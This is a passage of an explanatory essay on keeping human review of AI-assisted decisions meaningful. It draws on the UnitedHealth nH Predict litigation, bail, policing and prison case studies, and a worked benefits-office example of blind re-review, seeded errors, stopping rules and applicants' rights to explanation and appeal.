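UnitedHealth says that doctors make every denial. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly people such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The company says these directors judge each patient by Medicare's criteria and don't rely on the nH Predict software. It says coordinators use the software to plan a patient's discharge and help choose when to review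 her case, but set the review dates by their own clinical judgement.

Requiring a doctor only for refusals is sensible on paper, but Ross and Herman obtained internal documents that set targets for the coordinators. In 2022 they were to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected, and in 2023 within 1%. The company calculated this over groups of patients, so under the 2023 target, if the software projected 100 days for ten people combined, they could stay 101 days in total.

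A target like this leaves very little room for a patient who recovers slowly. An association of nursing homes told the Senate about a patient whose projected stay was 13.2 days but whose intravenous treatment was due to run for another 16 days. Sixteen extra days would use up the whole 1% allowance for 160 patients with ten-day projections. STAT described a coordinator who was handling 27 patients and had recently had 40 in one week. Patients who left early could offset long stays, and the 2023 target explicitly counted those who soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home.

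Even a perfect coordinator would often miss the target by chance. Suppose the projections average 17 days and are right on average, and individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days. The average stay of 30 patients would typically differ from the average projection by about 1.5 days (8 divided by the square root of 30), or nearly 9%. She would then exceed the 1% limit in about 45% of such groups without having kept anyone too long. Over hundreds of thousands of patients these differences largely average out, so it matters greatly whether managers applied the target to the whole company or to each coordinator.

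A NaviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several measures and didn't apply to any individual patient's care. But one of the documents listed it among an individual case manager's goals (case manager was another name for coordinator). Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in that job, said her supervisors held her personally to the target. NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and, by her account, for late paperwork.

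Whether the doctors decided independently is also in dispute. In 2021, coordinators complained that a physician kept cutting off patients they had marked as not ready to leave. A supervisor replied in internal messages that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company didn't know of these complaints and trains its physicians to read the whole file. The accounts come from only a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous, so they can't show how often this happened. Several also said the algorithm was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

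### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and the company told Healthcare Dive that the suit "has no merit". In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two claims about the insurance contract survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

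No court has decided that. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, leaves the question for later in the case. The order required UnitedHealth to hand over records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. It also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the patients' account, but stricter human reviewers could have produced the same rise.

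On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence and gave the patients until 14 October to submit expert evidence, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026). The defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits damages claims over prices that a regulator has reviewed. This matters because the patients say they overpaid for insurance that lacked the promised human review. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) indicates that in August they had not yet asked the court to approve a class action.

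The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", a figure that many people have repeated as fact. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, and that by the complaint's own estimate only about 0.2% of patients denied care appealed. Those few probably had stronger cases than most, so their success is very weak evidence about the rest. A reversal also means that the denial was wrong, not necessarily that the software's estimate was.

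### Freedom to disagree

UnitedHealth argued in court that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. But a coordinator can either approve more care or refer the patient to a doctor, who can deny it. Approving another week adds seven days to her own figures, so a target can influence which patients she refers, even if the doctors don't know about it.

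The benefits office could make the same mistake with a target that looks harmless. Its AI recommends 1,400 grants and 600 refusals a month. If 80 of the grants and 120 of the refusals were wrong, perfect caseworkers would make 1,440 grants, 2.9% more than the AI recommends. If the head told them to keep grants within 1% of the AI's total, they could make at most 1,414 and would have to refuse 26 people who qualify.

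A quota for overrides would be no better. Caseworkers who had to override 10% of recommendations would find 200 to override each month, whether or not those recommendations were wrong. The office should set no target for agreeing or overriding, and should judge caseworkers by having someone redo a sample of their files and check whether their decisions were right.

She also needs to be able to override the AI on her own. If she has to ask a supervisor before granting what the AI would refuse, the supervisor is the real decision-maker in those cases and should sign them. NaviHealth limited its staff in this way until November 2023. Ross and Herman reported that the nurses and therapists who handled requests for nursing-home rehabilitation couldn't approve it for most people who already lived permanently in a nursing home. They had to send those requests to physicians, who almost always refused,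 according to two employees. NaviHealth disputed this, but also said it didn't know its denial rates. It said the rule was meant to get expert judgement on complex cases, and dropped it after an internal review.

Appeals can discourage overrides too. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that she had too many appeals, and NaviHealth wanted staff to ask patients why they had appealed. The company said it wanted the answers to improve its service, and a benefits office would also want to know why applicants appeal. But a caseworker has a reason to talk applicants out of appealing if appeals count against her.

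A reviewer's manager should not benefit when the reviewer agrees with the AI. NaviHealth originally offered insurers a share in any savings. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a company spokesperson saying the predictions "are estimates only", while the company told health plans on its website that they could significantly reduce the cost of unnecessary care. Both statements could be true, and some nursing homes did keep patients longer than necessary. Still, people who review decisions for a company that sells savings need protection from its sales staff. In the benefits office, caseworkers could report to the team leader who monitors refusals, as long as she has no savings target.

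### Training reviewers to find mistakes

UnitedHealth says that new medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks, with specialists in each type of facility. Most offices would provide far less, but even long training is no protection if it teaches people to defend the system. Ross and Herman quote a document that told case managers how to respond when a nurse argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave. The case managers were to point out that the projection was based on similar patients, and the document suggested asking, "Why would this patient be any different?"

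NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence. The question is a good one if the reviewer wants an answer, since anyone who overrides an AI ought to know what is different about the case, but it does harm when she uses it to end the conversation. Managers also asked whether staff who repeatedly went beyond the projection needed retraining, which makes training a mild punishment for disagreeing.

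General training about AI doesn't seem to be enough either, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had received it and still did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Feedback looks more promising, because Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they got immediate feedback and were paid for being right.

The benefits office could therefore have each new caseworker decide 40 old files from self-employed applicants and show her the correct answer after each one. At 12 minutes a file, this takes a day. The set should include about 12 wrong AI recommendations, the same share as in real self-employed cases, because more mistakes would teach her to distrust good advice.

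### How reviewers lose their skill

Training fades without practice on the job. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI which marks suspicious spots on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

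Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But they didn't randomly assign centres to use the AI, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the fall. A heavier workload is one possible cause. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with the AI, which was 74% more than in the first, and hurried doctors find less. Detection with the AI was 25.3%, below the unaided rate before the centres had it, which also suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. The study doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice.

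Skill loss matters less when a tool is always available and almost never wrong, as with accountants who have lost the habit of long division. It matters more for caseworkers because they are there to catch the AI's mistakes. If they lost about a fifth of their ability, as the Polish doctors seemed to, they would catch around 63 of the 200 wrong recommendations a month, down from 80.

Research on pilots suggests that people who rely on automation lose thinking skills before manual ones, and a caseworker's job is nearly all thinking. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even among those who seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display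 or recognising a failed instrument.

The obvious remedy is for reviewers to work regularly without the AI. The four reviewers have 80 spare hours a month between them, enough for 240 files at 20 minutes each, or 60 per reviewer. The office needs samples of unaided work anyway. Since caseworkers alone are right less often than the AI, someone should compare their answer with its recommendation before the letter goes out, so that applicants don't suffer from the extra mistakes.

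Caseworkers could also rotate through appeals, for example for one month in six, where they would meet people whom the office had wrongly refused and find out why. The evidence for both remedies is indirect. The pilot study suggests which skills need practice but didn't test a practice schedule, and the amount of unaided work needed probably differs between jobs.

### Signs that a reviewer's post has become a formality

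An office can look for most of these signs without any statistics:

- The number of files multiplied by the minutes each one needs comes to more than the hours available.
- Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing takes a form, a meeting or a supervisor's permission.
- Her appraisal mentions how often she departs from the AI, or how many people appeal.
- Staff who disagree often get sent for retraining, and staff who never disagree don't.
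- Her manager has to meet a savings target that her overrides make harder to reach.
- She can't open the original documents or phone the applicant.
- She explains refusals by saying that the system decided, or that she is only passing on the message.
- She hasn't decided a case without the AI for months.
- She never finds out which of her decisions were wrong.

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. A new caseworker may need a supervisor's permission for a few weeks, and the phone may be off limits for privacy reasons. The first sign has no innocent explanation, because if the files need more hours than she has, she can't be reviewing every one, however skilled and independent she is.

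## Checking that people are still deciding

A caseworker can have enough time, training and authority and still sign whatever the AI recommends. To check this, a manager will probably look first at her override rate, the share of recommendations she departs from. Any office can count overrides, but a manager can't tell from the count alone whether the caseworker is working carefully or guessing.

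### What an override rate can hide

The benefits office's caseworkers override 90 correct recommendations and 80 wrong ones a month. These 170 overrides make up 8.5% of cases, and 89.5% of the caseworkers' decisions are right. If they stopped reading the files and overrode 170 at random, about 153 of those overrides would replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision, and only 17 would fix a wrong one. The override rate would still be 8.5%, but accuracy would fall to 83.2%, which is lower than it was before the caseworkers had the AI.

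| Who handles the 2,000 cases | Right recommendations overridden (of 1,800) | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 200) | Override rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect caseworker | 0 | 200 | 10% | 100% |
| The office's caseworkers | 90 | 80 | 8.5% | 89.5% |
| Someone overriding at random | 153 | 17 | 8.5% | 83.2% |
| A rushed reviewer who accepts nearly everything | 18 | 20 | 1.9% | 90.1% |

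Accuracy alone would mislead the office too, as the rushed reviewer shows. The office needs to know how many right recommendations people override and how many wrong ones. The office also can't set a fixed target for the override rate, because the correct rate depends on how often the AI is right. If a new version of the AI were right in 97% of cases, a perfect caseworker would override only 3% of its recommendations.

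People can override an algorithm often and still override it badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in a large American city, where 62 judges saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including 54% of those to detain, so they were not just rubber-stamping them. But 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done while releasing the same share of defendants, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin. The 10% who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others did.

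"Worse" here means that more of the people a judge released missed court or faced a new arrest. As in the Wisconsin trial, no one knows what detained people would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this using the fact that defendants came before stricter or more lenient judges more or less by chance, and the estimates depend on that method. They also evaluated judges only on misconduct before trial, though preventing it is the only goal the law in this city gives bail judges.

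A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to score how likely a woman who reports domestic violence is to suffer it again. Officers can change the score, but officials said officers accept it about 95% of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, The Star, 2024, reprinted from The New York Times). In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women killed had been rated negligible or low risk.

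These alarming figures don't show that officers had stopped deciding. The review covered only cases that ended in a killing, so it can't show how often scores were wrong overall. The 95% figure may also be old, since AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) attributes it to a 2014 study. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, repeats the figure. The auditors' more telling finding, in text copied to the AI Incident Database, is that officers raise scores even less often when they feel overworked. The program doesn't become more accurate when the police are busy, so some of those officers were probably accepting scores they would otherwise have changed. Spain announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

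### Log the agreements too

The ICO's *Human review* guidance tells organisations to log every override and the reason for it. The benefits office should log agreements as well, because the AI's mistakes reach applicants when a caseworker agrees with them. For each file, the log should record:

- the version of the AI and exactly what the caseworker's screen showed
- any decision she recorded before she saw the recommendation
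- her final decision and the document she clicked as decisive
- which documents she opened, and for how long
- whether the applicant belongs to a group the office watches, such as the self-employed
- any later appeal or correction

Written reasons are weaker evidence that people are still deciding than they seem. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers discussing families. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they departed from a score, they explained that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or to particular risk factors. That explanation may often be true, but it would justify almost any override.

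### Decide a sample again, blind

Each month the office should draw 180 files at random and give each to a second caseworker, who sees the original documents but not the AI's output or the first decision. At 20 minutes a file this takes 60 hours, and it also gives caseworkers practice deciding without the AI. The sample has to include files on which the AI and the first caseworker agreed, because an audit of overrides alone would miss all 120 wrong recommendations that caseworkers sign each month.

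The second caseworker also makes mistakes. If she is right 85% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she will disagree with the AI on about 40 of the 180 files, and the AI will be right in about 24 of those. A senior colleague therefore has to settle the disagreements, without knowing which answer came from the AI. Settling them takes another 20 hours, at half an hour each, which uses up the 80 hours a month the four reviewers have to spare. In about three files, the AI and the second caseworker will make the same mistake, and nobody will notice.

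According to Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, its caseworkers routinely review a random mix of claims that an algorithm has scored as high-risk or low-risk, without seeing the scores. The campaign group Foxglove relays this account in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*. If the account is right, the scores can't anchor caseworkers' judgement, and the department could check whether they find more problems in the claims with high scores.

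### Seeded errors

The blind sample contains about 162 correct recommendations, enough for a good estimate of how often caseworkers accept them. But it contains only about 18 wrong ones, so if caseworkers caught seven of those, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 61%.

The office can create more wrong recommendations by seeding errors, which means deliberately giving caseworkers wrong recommendations to measure whether they catch them. The ICO suggests something similar, "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people programming with an AI agent, planted defects in some of the tasks. It distinguishes how carefully people think they checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they found and dealt with the defect. People's own view of how carefully they checked can be a poor measure, as in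 the Beijing knee study, where clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, once ran such a test by accident. Workers on its child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. A glitch fed the tool wrong data, often zeros where there should have been a record, so some scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen. They found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

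This is encouraging because these were real decisions and nobody knew about the test. The workers also had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score, and a good override needs that information. However, most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and even a correct score is only a prediction, so we can't tell from the study how many children the workers' judgement protected.

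### How many errors to seed

Suppose the office seeds 60 errors in a month and caseworkers catch 24, or 40%. With so few errors, that percentage can vary a good deal by chance. The standard error, which measures this variation, is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 60, or about 6.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true catch rate is plausibly between 28% and 52%.

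To get within 5 points either way, the office would need about 370 seeded errors (1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05²). At 60 a month, that would take just over six months, and at 12 minutes a file, it would take 74 hours of caseworkers' time in total.

These numbers are too small to judge individual reviewers. Each of the four would get 15 seeded errors a month, and a reviewer who caught six could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 15% to 65%.

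The seeded errors should also resemble the ones the AI really makes, because a set of glaring mistakes would make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. Self-employed applicants account for 60 of the AI's 200 monthly mistakes, so they should account for 18 of the 60 seeded errors. The 24 catches might then include 14 of those 18 but only 10 of the other 42, and the office could see where its reviewers need help. Some seeded errors should be omissions, such as a summary that leaves out a disabled child.

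The office also should not reward caseworkers only for catching errors. A caseworker who overrode every recommendation would catch all the seeded errors but also reject 1,800 correct recommendations. Her catch rate is informative only alongside the share of correct recommendations she accepts, which comes from the blind sample.

### Protecting applicants and telling staff

Seeded errors are safest in closed files whose correct answer a senior caseworker has already confirmed. The office changes the names and dates, reverses the recommendation, rewrites the explanation to match and puts the file in the ordinary queue. This is more complicated than using live applications, where an uncaught error could leave someone unable to pay their rent.

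The software should keep a list of the test files, hide that list from caseworkers, and block any letter or payment for a file on it. Someone outside the team should compare the list with the outgoing post every day, in case the block fails. If a caseworker wants to phone the "applicant", the number in the file should reach the audit team, who can tell her it is a test and count her doubt as a catch. The office should also leave test files out of its statistics and out of any data the developer uses to improve the AI.

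Before the tests start, the office should tell staff that some files contain seeded errors, roughly how many errors there are, and that nobody will use the results for pay or discipline. It shouldn't reveal which files contain them. In the workshops on overseeing an AI grader, Faas and colleagues found that people wanted to understand their role and responsibilities clearly. Hidden tests would confuse them about both. Each week, caseworkers should see the seeded errors they handled, with the right answers, to give them some of the quick feedback that ordinary casework lacks.

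Caseworkers who know about the tests will probably be more alert. This distorts the result if the office tests only during an announced week, but if the tests never stop, the extra alertness becomes part of how caseworkers normally work.

### Compare times, reviewers and applicants

Time per case is useful for spotting reviews that were too short to cover the evidence. A caseworker who signs after 90 seconds hasn't read 14 bank statements. But a long time proves little, since she may have left the file open while doing something else. Comparing her own times across cases is more useful. If she spends as long on a case with three clear payslips as on a self-employed plumber's case, she may not be reading either properly.

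The office can compare reviewers fairly only if it assigns files at random. If each reviewer handles 500 files a month and the override rate is 8.5%, chance alone would spread reviewers between about 30 and 55 overrides. The team leader should read the files of anyone well outside that range before drawing conclusions, because that person could be the best reviewer in the office, as the bail judges show. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the numbers.

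Comparisons between applicants should separate recommended refusals from recommended grants, because people may review one kind and accept the other without review, as the ICO found in hiring. They should also separate groups of people, because an overall rate can hide differences between groups, as a Canadian audit shows.

Canada's prison service uses a formula called the Custody Rating Scale to recommend minimum, medium or maximum security for each new prisoner. It is an older statistical tool rather than AI, but staff use it in the same way, and a manager has to approve each override. The Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022) reported that staff overrode 30% of its results, almost half of them upwards. On its own, that might look like healthy independence. Divided by group, it looks very different:

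| Override | Indigenous prisoners | Non-Indigenous prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Women moved up from minimum security | 53% | 27% |
| Men moved up from minimum security | 46% | 33% |
| Prisoners moved down from medium security | 10% | 19% |

The auditors then read 20 files in which staff had given an Indigenous prisoner a higher level than the scale recommended. Policy required staff to consider whether culturally appropriate or restorative options could reduce the risk, but the auditors found no evidence of this in any of the files. The prison service hadn't been monitoring this, even though managers were approving the overrides.

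The audit doesn't establish how many overrides were wrong, because the auditors didn't compare them with what the prisoners went on to do, and the 20 files were a targeted selection. The scale may also have been unreliable, since the service had last validated it in 2012. But the auditors first found a large gap between groups and then a specific duty that staff had neglected, which is a good order to work in. The Auditor General of Canada recommended that the service monitor the level of overrides and the reasons for them.

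### Decide in advance when to stop

An office that waits for a bad result before deciding what counts as bad will be tempted to explain it away. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises people who rely on human checks to decide beforehand what observation would show that a check works. The ICO likewise wants a written test plan with a target accuracy and an acceptable tolerance. The benefits office might set these limits:

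| What the office watches | Usual figure | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed applicants the AI recommends refusing | 15 of 50 a week | More than 25 | The team leader switches off recommendations for that group the same day |
| Wrong recommendations found in the blind sample | 15 of 180 a month | More than 26 | She switches off all recommendations |
| Seeded errors caught | 24 of 60 a month | Fewer than 15 | The office cuts caseloads and treats its decisions as automated until the catch rate recovers |
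| Seeded errors that reach an applicant | None | One | Seeding stops until someone finds out how it happened |

The weekly limit would have had about a 90% chance of catching the faulty update in its first week. The update added 60 wrong refusals a month, which would double the weekly number of recommended refusals for self-employed applicants to about 30. If each of these applicants normally has a 30% chance of a recommended refusal, chance alone would push the weekly number above the limit of 25 only about once in 20 years.

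When people miss seeded errors, the office should respond differently because the AI may be working well. The office can no longer claim that people are deciding. Until they are, applicants should get the safeguards the law gives people facing automated decisions.

A stopping rule works only if the office has enough staff to follow it. Deciding all 2,000 files without the AI, at 20 minutes each, would take 667 hours a month, and the four reviewers have 480. The ICO suggests arranging a fallback and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the system. For the benefits office, that means knowing which staff would move to reviewing files and which applications could wait. Switching off recommendations only for self-employed applicants would be much easier, because caseworkers already decide those cases before they see the AI's answer.

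After stopping, the office also has to reopen the decisions it made since the fault began. It can identify them from the log, which records the version of the AI used for each one.

### What tests of oversight can't settle

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation meets the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has been warned about trusting the AI too much and whether there is a stop button. The auditor could instead run an experiment to see whether the overseer notices bad outputs and overrides them correctly.

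Checklists are easy to complete, but they record that a safeguard exists rather than what it achieves. The rushed reviewer could have a training certificate and a stop button and still sign off on 180 of the AI's mistakes a month. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls this "compliance theater", a control that fits the policy's description without reducing the risk. Even a careful checklist has this weakness. Punzi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements for developers into detailed guiding questions for recruitment tools, but left it to later research to measure how well the questions work.

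Langer and colleagues point out that experiments take expertise and money, that results from one workplace may not apply in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them after an update or a change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing where it gives no clear answer. The benefits office could nearly do both with its current staff. Its blind sample and seeded errors take about 92 hours a month, and its four reviewers have 80 to spare. An employer that fills five posts a year could never collect 370 seeded errors, so it would have to rely on the developer's tests with other customers, whose managers may be more careful than its own.

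Langer and colleagues add that without agreed standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best available. The law won't resolve this soon, because the AI Act's duties for uses such as public benefits don't apply until December 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until then, only contracts can settle whether human oversight is real. An office that wants to seed errors should therefore require, in its contract to buy the AI, software that can display false recommendations.

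People may also behave differently because they are being tested. Caseworkers might learn to recognise the seeded files, perhaps because the bank statements use an old layout, and check only those carefully. If the log shows that they spend twice as long on seeded files as on similar real ones, they have probably worked out which is which, and the catch rate overstates how well they check real files. Research on oversight has the same problem on a larger scale. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments use artificial tasks and indirect measures, and that little is known about how people oversee AI at work.

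The hardest problem is that many decisions have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. When the cleaner asks the office to waive her £1,800 debt, a blind second decision can show whether two caseworkers agree, but not which of them is right. The office also can't test caseworkers by planting a wrong verdict in a case like hers, but it can leave the March phone call out of the AI's summary and count how many caseworkers find it in the file.

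## Giving reasons, hearing challenges and answering for harm

Suppose the plumber applies while the benefits office is still using its old screen. The AI counts £300 of his savings as earnings, which takes him over the £1,000 limit, and the caseworker confirms the recommended refusal within a minute. A week later, the plumber gets a refusal letter stating that his income was too high. He knows it wasn't, but he can't tell from the letter what the office counted as income.

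### Separating her reasons from the AI's

The office's log helps managers check whether caseworkers are still deciding. The plumber, and anyone who looks at his case again, needs a record of why the office refused him, with the AI's reasons kept apart from the caseworker's. His would look like this:

| | The AI | The caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Income in March | £1,043.17 | £1,043.17 |
| The £300 paid in on 12 March | Earnings | Nothing recorded |
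| Documents used | Current account statement | None opened |
| Reason for refusing | Income exceeds limit | "Income exceeds limit", pasted in |

A simple test is whether the caseworker's column would justify the decision without the AI's column. Here it wouldn't, because she adopted a number without looking at the payments behind it. If the AI also drafted the letter, the record should include the draft and her changes. Otherwise the plumber may mistake the AI's fluent paragraph for her reasoning.

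A decision-maker who refuses an applicant should record her reasons before the refusal letter goes out. Once the applicant complains, she has an interest in defending the refusal, and she can probably find something in a long file that seems to support it. Even reasons recorded on time can mislead if she had already read the AI's recommendation, so a decision she recorded before seeing it is better evidence of her own judgment.

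### State v. Loomis

American judges face a similar test. In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending, rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company that made COMPAS wouldn't reveal how it calculated the scores.

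In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It held that a judge may consider a risk score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The court required written warnings with every score, including that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about how they classify minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

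The ruling is hard to apply consistently. If the other factors have to justify the sentence by themselves, the score should never change a sentence, and it is unclear why a judge should see it. If the score is decisive in even one case, it has determined that sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. Nobody reading a judge's reasons could reliably tell whether the judge had considered the score or relied on it. Loomis's judge later said he would have given the same sentence without the score, which may well be true, but nobody can check it.

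A defender of the ruling could reply that a score is useful for confirming a judgement or prompting a second look at the file. That is a sensible use, but it works best if the judge sees the score only after reaching a view, which the court didn't require.

In a 2017 comment on the case, the *Harvard Law Review* criticised the warnings for encouraging judges to doubt the scores without indicating how much. Later evidence supports this worry. The clinicians in the Beijing knee study had been warned about their AI's mistakes but still followed many of them.

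Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into his score, but not how COMPAS weighted them. The Wisconsin court thought this was enough. The EU's Court of Justice has since treated secret methods very differently.

### What the applicant can find out

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, and the firm claimed that the details were protected as a trade secret. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good, according to the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

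The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The Court of Justice thought that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be an adequate explanation, because most people couldn't understand either one. It suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

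A company that claims a trade secret must now show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much she may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would reveal a trade secret. Under this approach, Loomis might still not have seen the formula, but someone independent of the company could have examined it.

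The plumber's case shows why the Court's suggestion about different data needs care. The office could truthfully tell him that he would have qualified if he had earned £44 less, but he might then turn down work next month. The office could also tell him that he would have qualified if it hadn't counted the £300 on 12 March as earnings. He would see the mistake at once because he knows where the money came from. An explanation should therefore identify the facts the office might have got wrong before it tells the applicant what he could do differently.

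The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling is limited to solely automated decisions, a category that has included some credit scores since the SCHUFA case, and it doesn't bind British courts. When a caseworker actually makes the decision, the EU's AI Act provides a different right, set out in *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (European Union, 2024). It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if they significantly affect someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

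Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that this date still holds for provisions that the EU hadn't postponed, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) didn't postpone Article 86. But the right it grants depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules for Annex III don't apply until 2 December 2027. The most natural reading is that the right is formally in force but has nothing to apply to until then. An applicant in Lyon could wait even longer, because public authorities have extra time for systems already in use.

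The British office could now give the plumber a useful explanation: "An AI system recommended refusing your application. It counted £1,043.17 as income in March, including £300 paid in on the 12th. [Name], a caseworker, accepted that figure without checking the payments. If the £300 wasn't earnings, call [number] and we will look again." Few offices would want to admit that the caseworker didn't check the payments, but if she opened no documents, a letter saying she "reviewed" the application would be false.

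### Who looks at the case again

The plumber calls and says the £300 came from his savings. The office should pass his case to someone who took no part in the first decision and can reverse it without asking permission. On the responsibility chart, this person is the appeals officer.

She should listen to him, read the bank statements and reach her own decision before she opens the caseworker's decision or the AI's recommendation. If she read them first, there would seem to be two opinions against him, when the caseworker had only copied the AI's. She needs to see both afterwards to find out what went wrong and whether it happened to anyone else. Running his file through the same AI again wouldn't help much, because it would probably count the £300 the same way.

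If an official upholds a refusal, the applicant should be able to appeal to someone outside the office. In Britain, people refused a benefit can usually appeal to an independent tribunal, which considers the facts for itself and can replace the decision with its own. An outside hearing also protects applicants when an office has come to trust its AI too much.

The plumber has rent to pay while he waits. The office could pay him provisionally and recover the money if he loses, but then he might end up with a debt like the cleaner's. Deciding simple challenges within days would be better, and this one needs only a phone call and a savings statement.

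### The person decided about

Most research on human oversight examines whether a doctor, judge or caseworker uses AI well. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that this focus on the professional neglects the person whose life the decision affects. That person also needs to be able to understand the decision, question it and help shape it.

The criticism is fair. An office could spend years improving how often its caseworkers catch errors without asking applicants whether they understood their letters. It could easily find out by showing draft letters to 20 recent applicants and asking each what the office had counted and what they would do if it was wrong.

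Ji also criticises research on "recourse", which studies how people can reverse a decision that went against them, for example by changing something about themselves that the system takes into account. This research usually takes the person's goal for granted, whether that is a loan, a job or a university place. Ji asks how people came to want that goal and whether they can still reject it. This matters more for a student choosing a career on an AI's advice than for the plumber, who knew he needed money before any AI was involved.

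Ji's essay is a philosophical argument and doesn't test its proposals. Relying on applicants to protect themselves is also risky. The plumber is confident on the phone and keeps his statements, but someone who is ill, ashamed or unsure of her English may accept a wrong refusal. She depends on the caseworker getting the decision right the first time, which is a good reason to keep studying caseworkers too.

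### When the mistake affects more than one person

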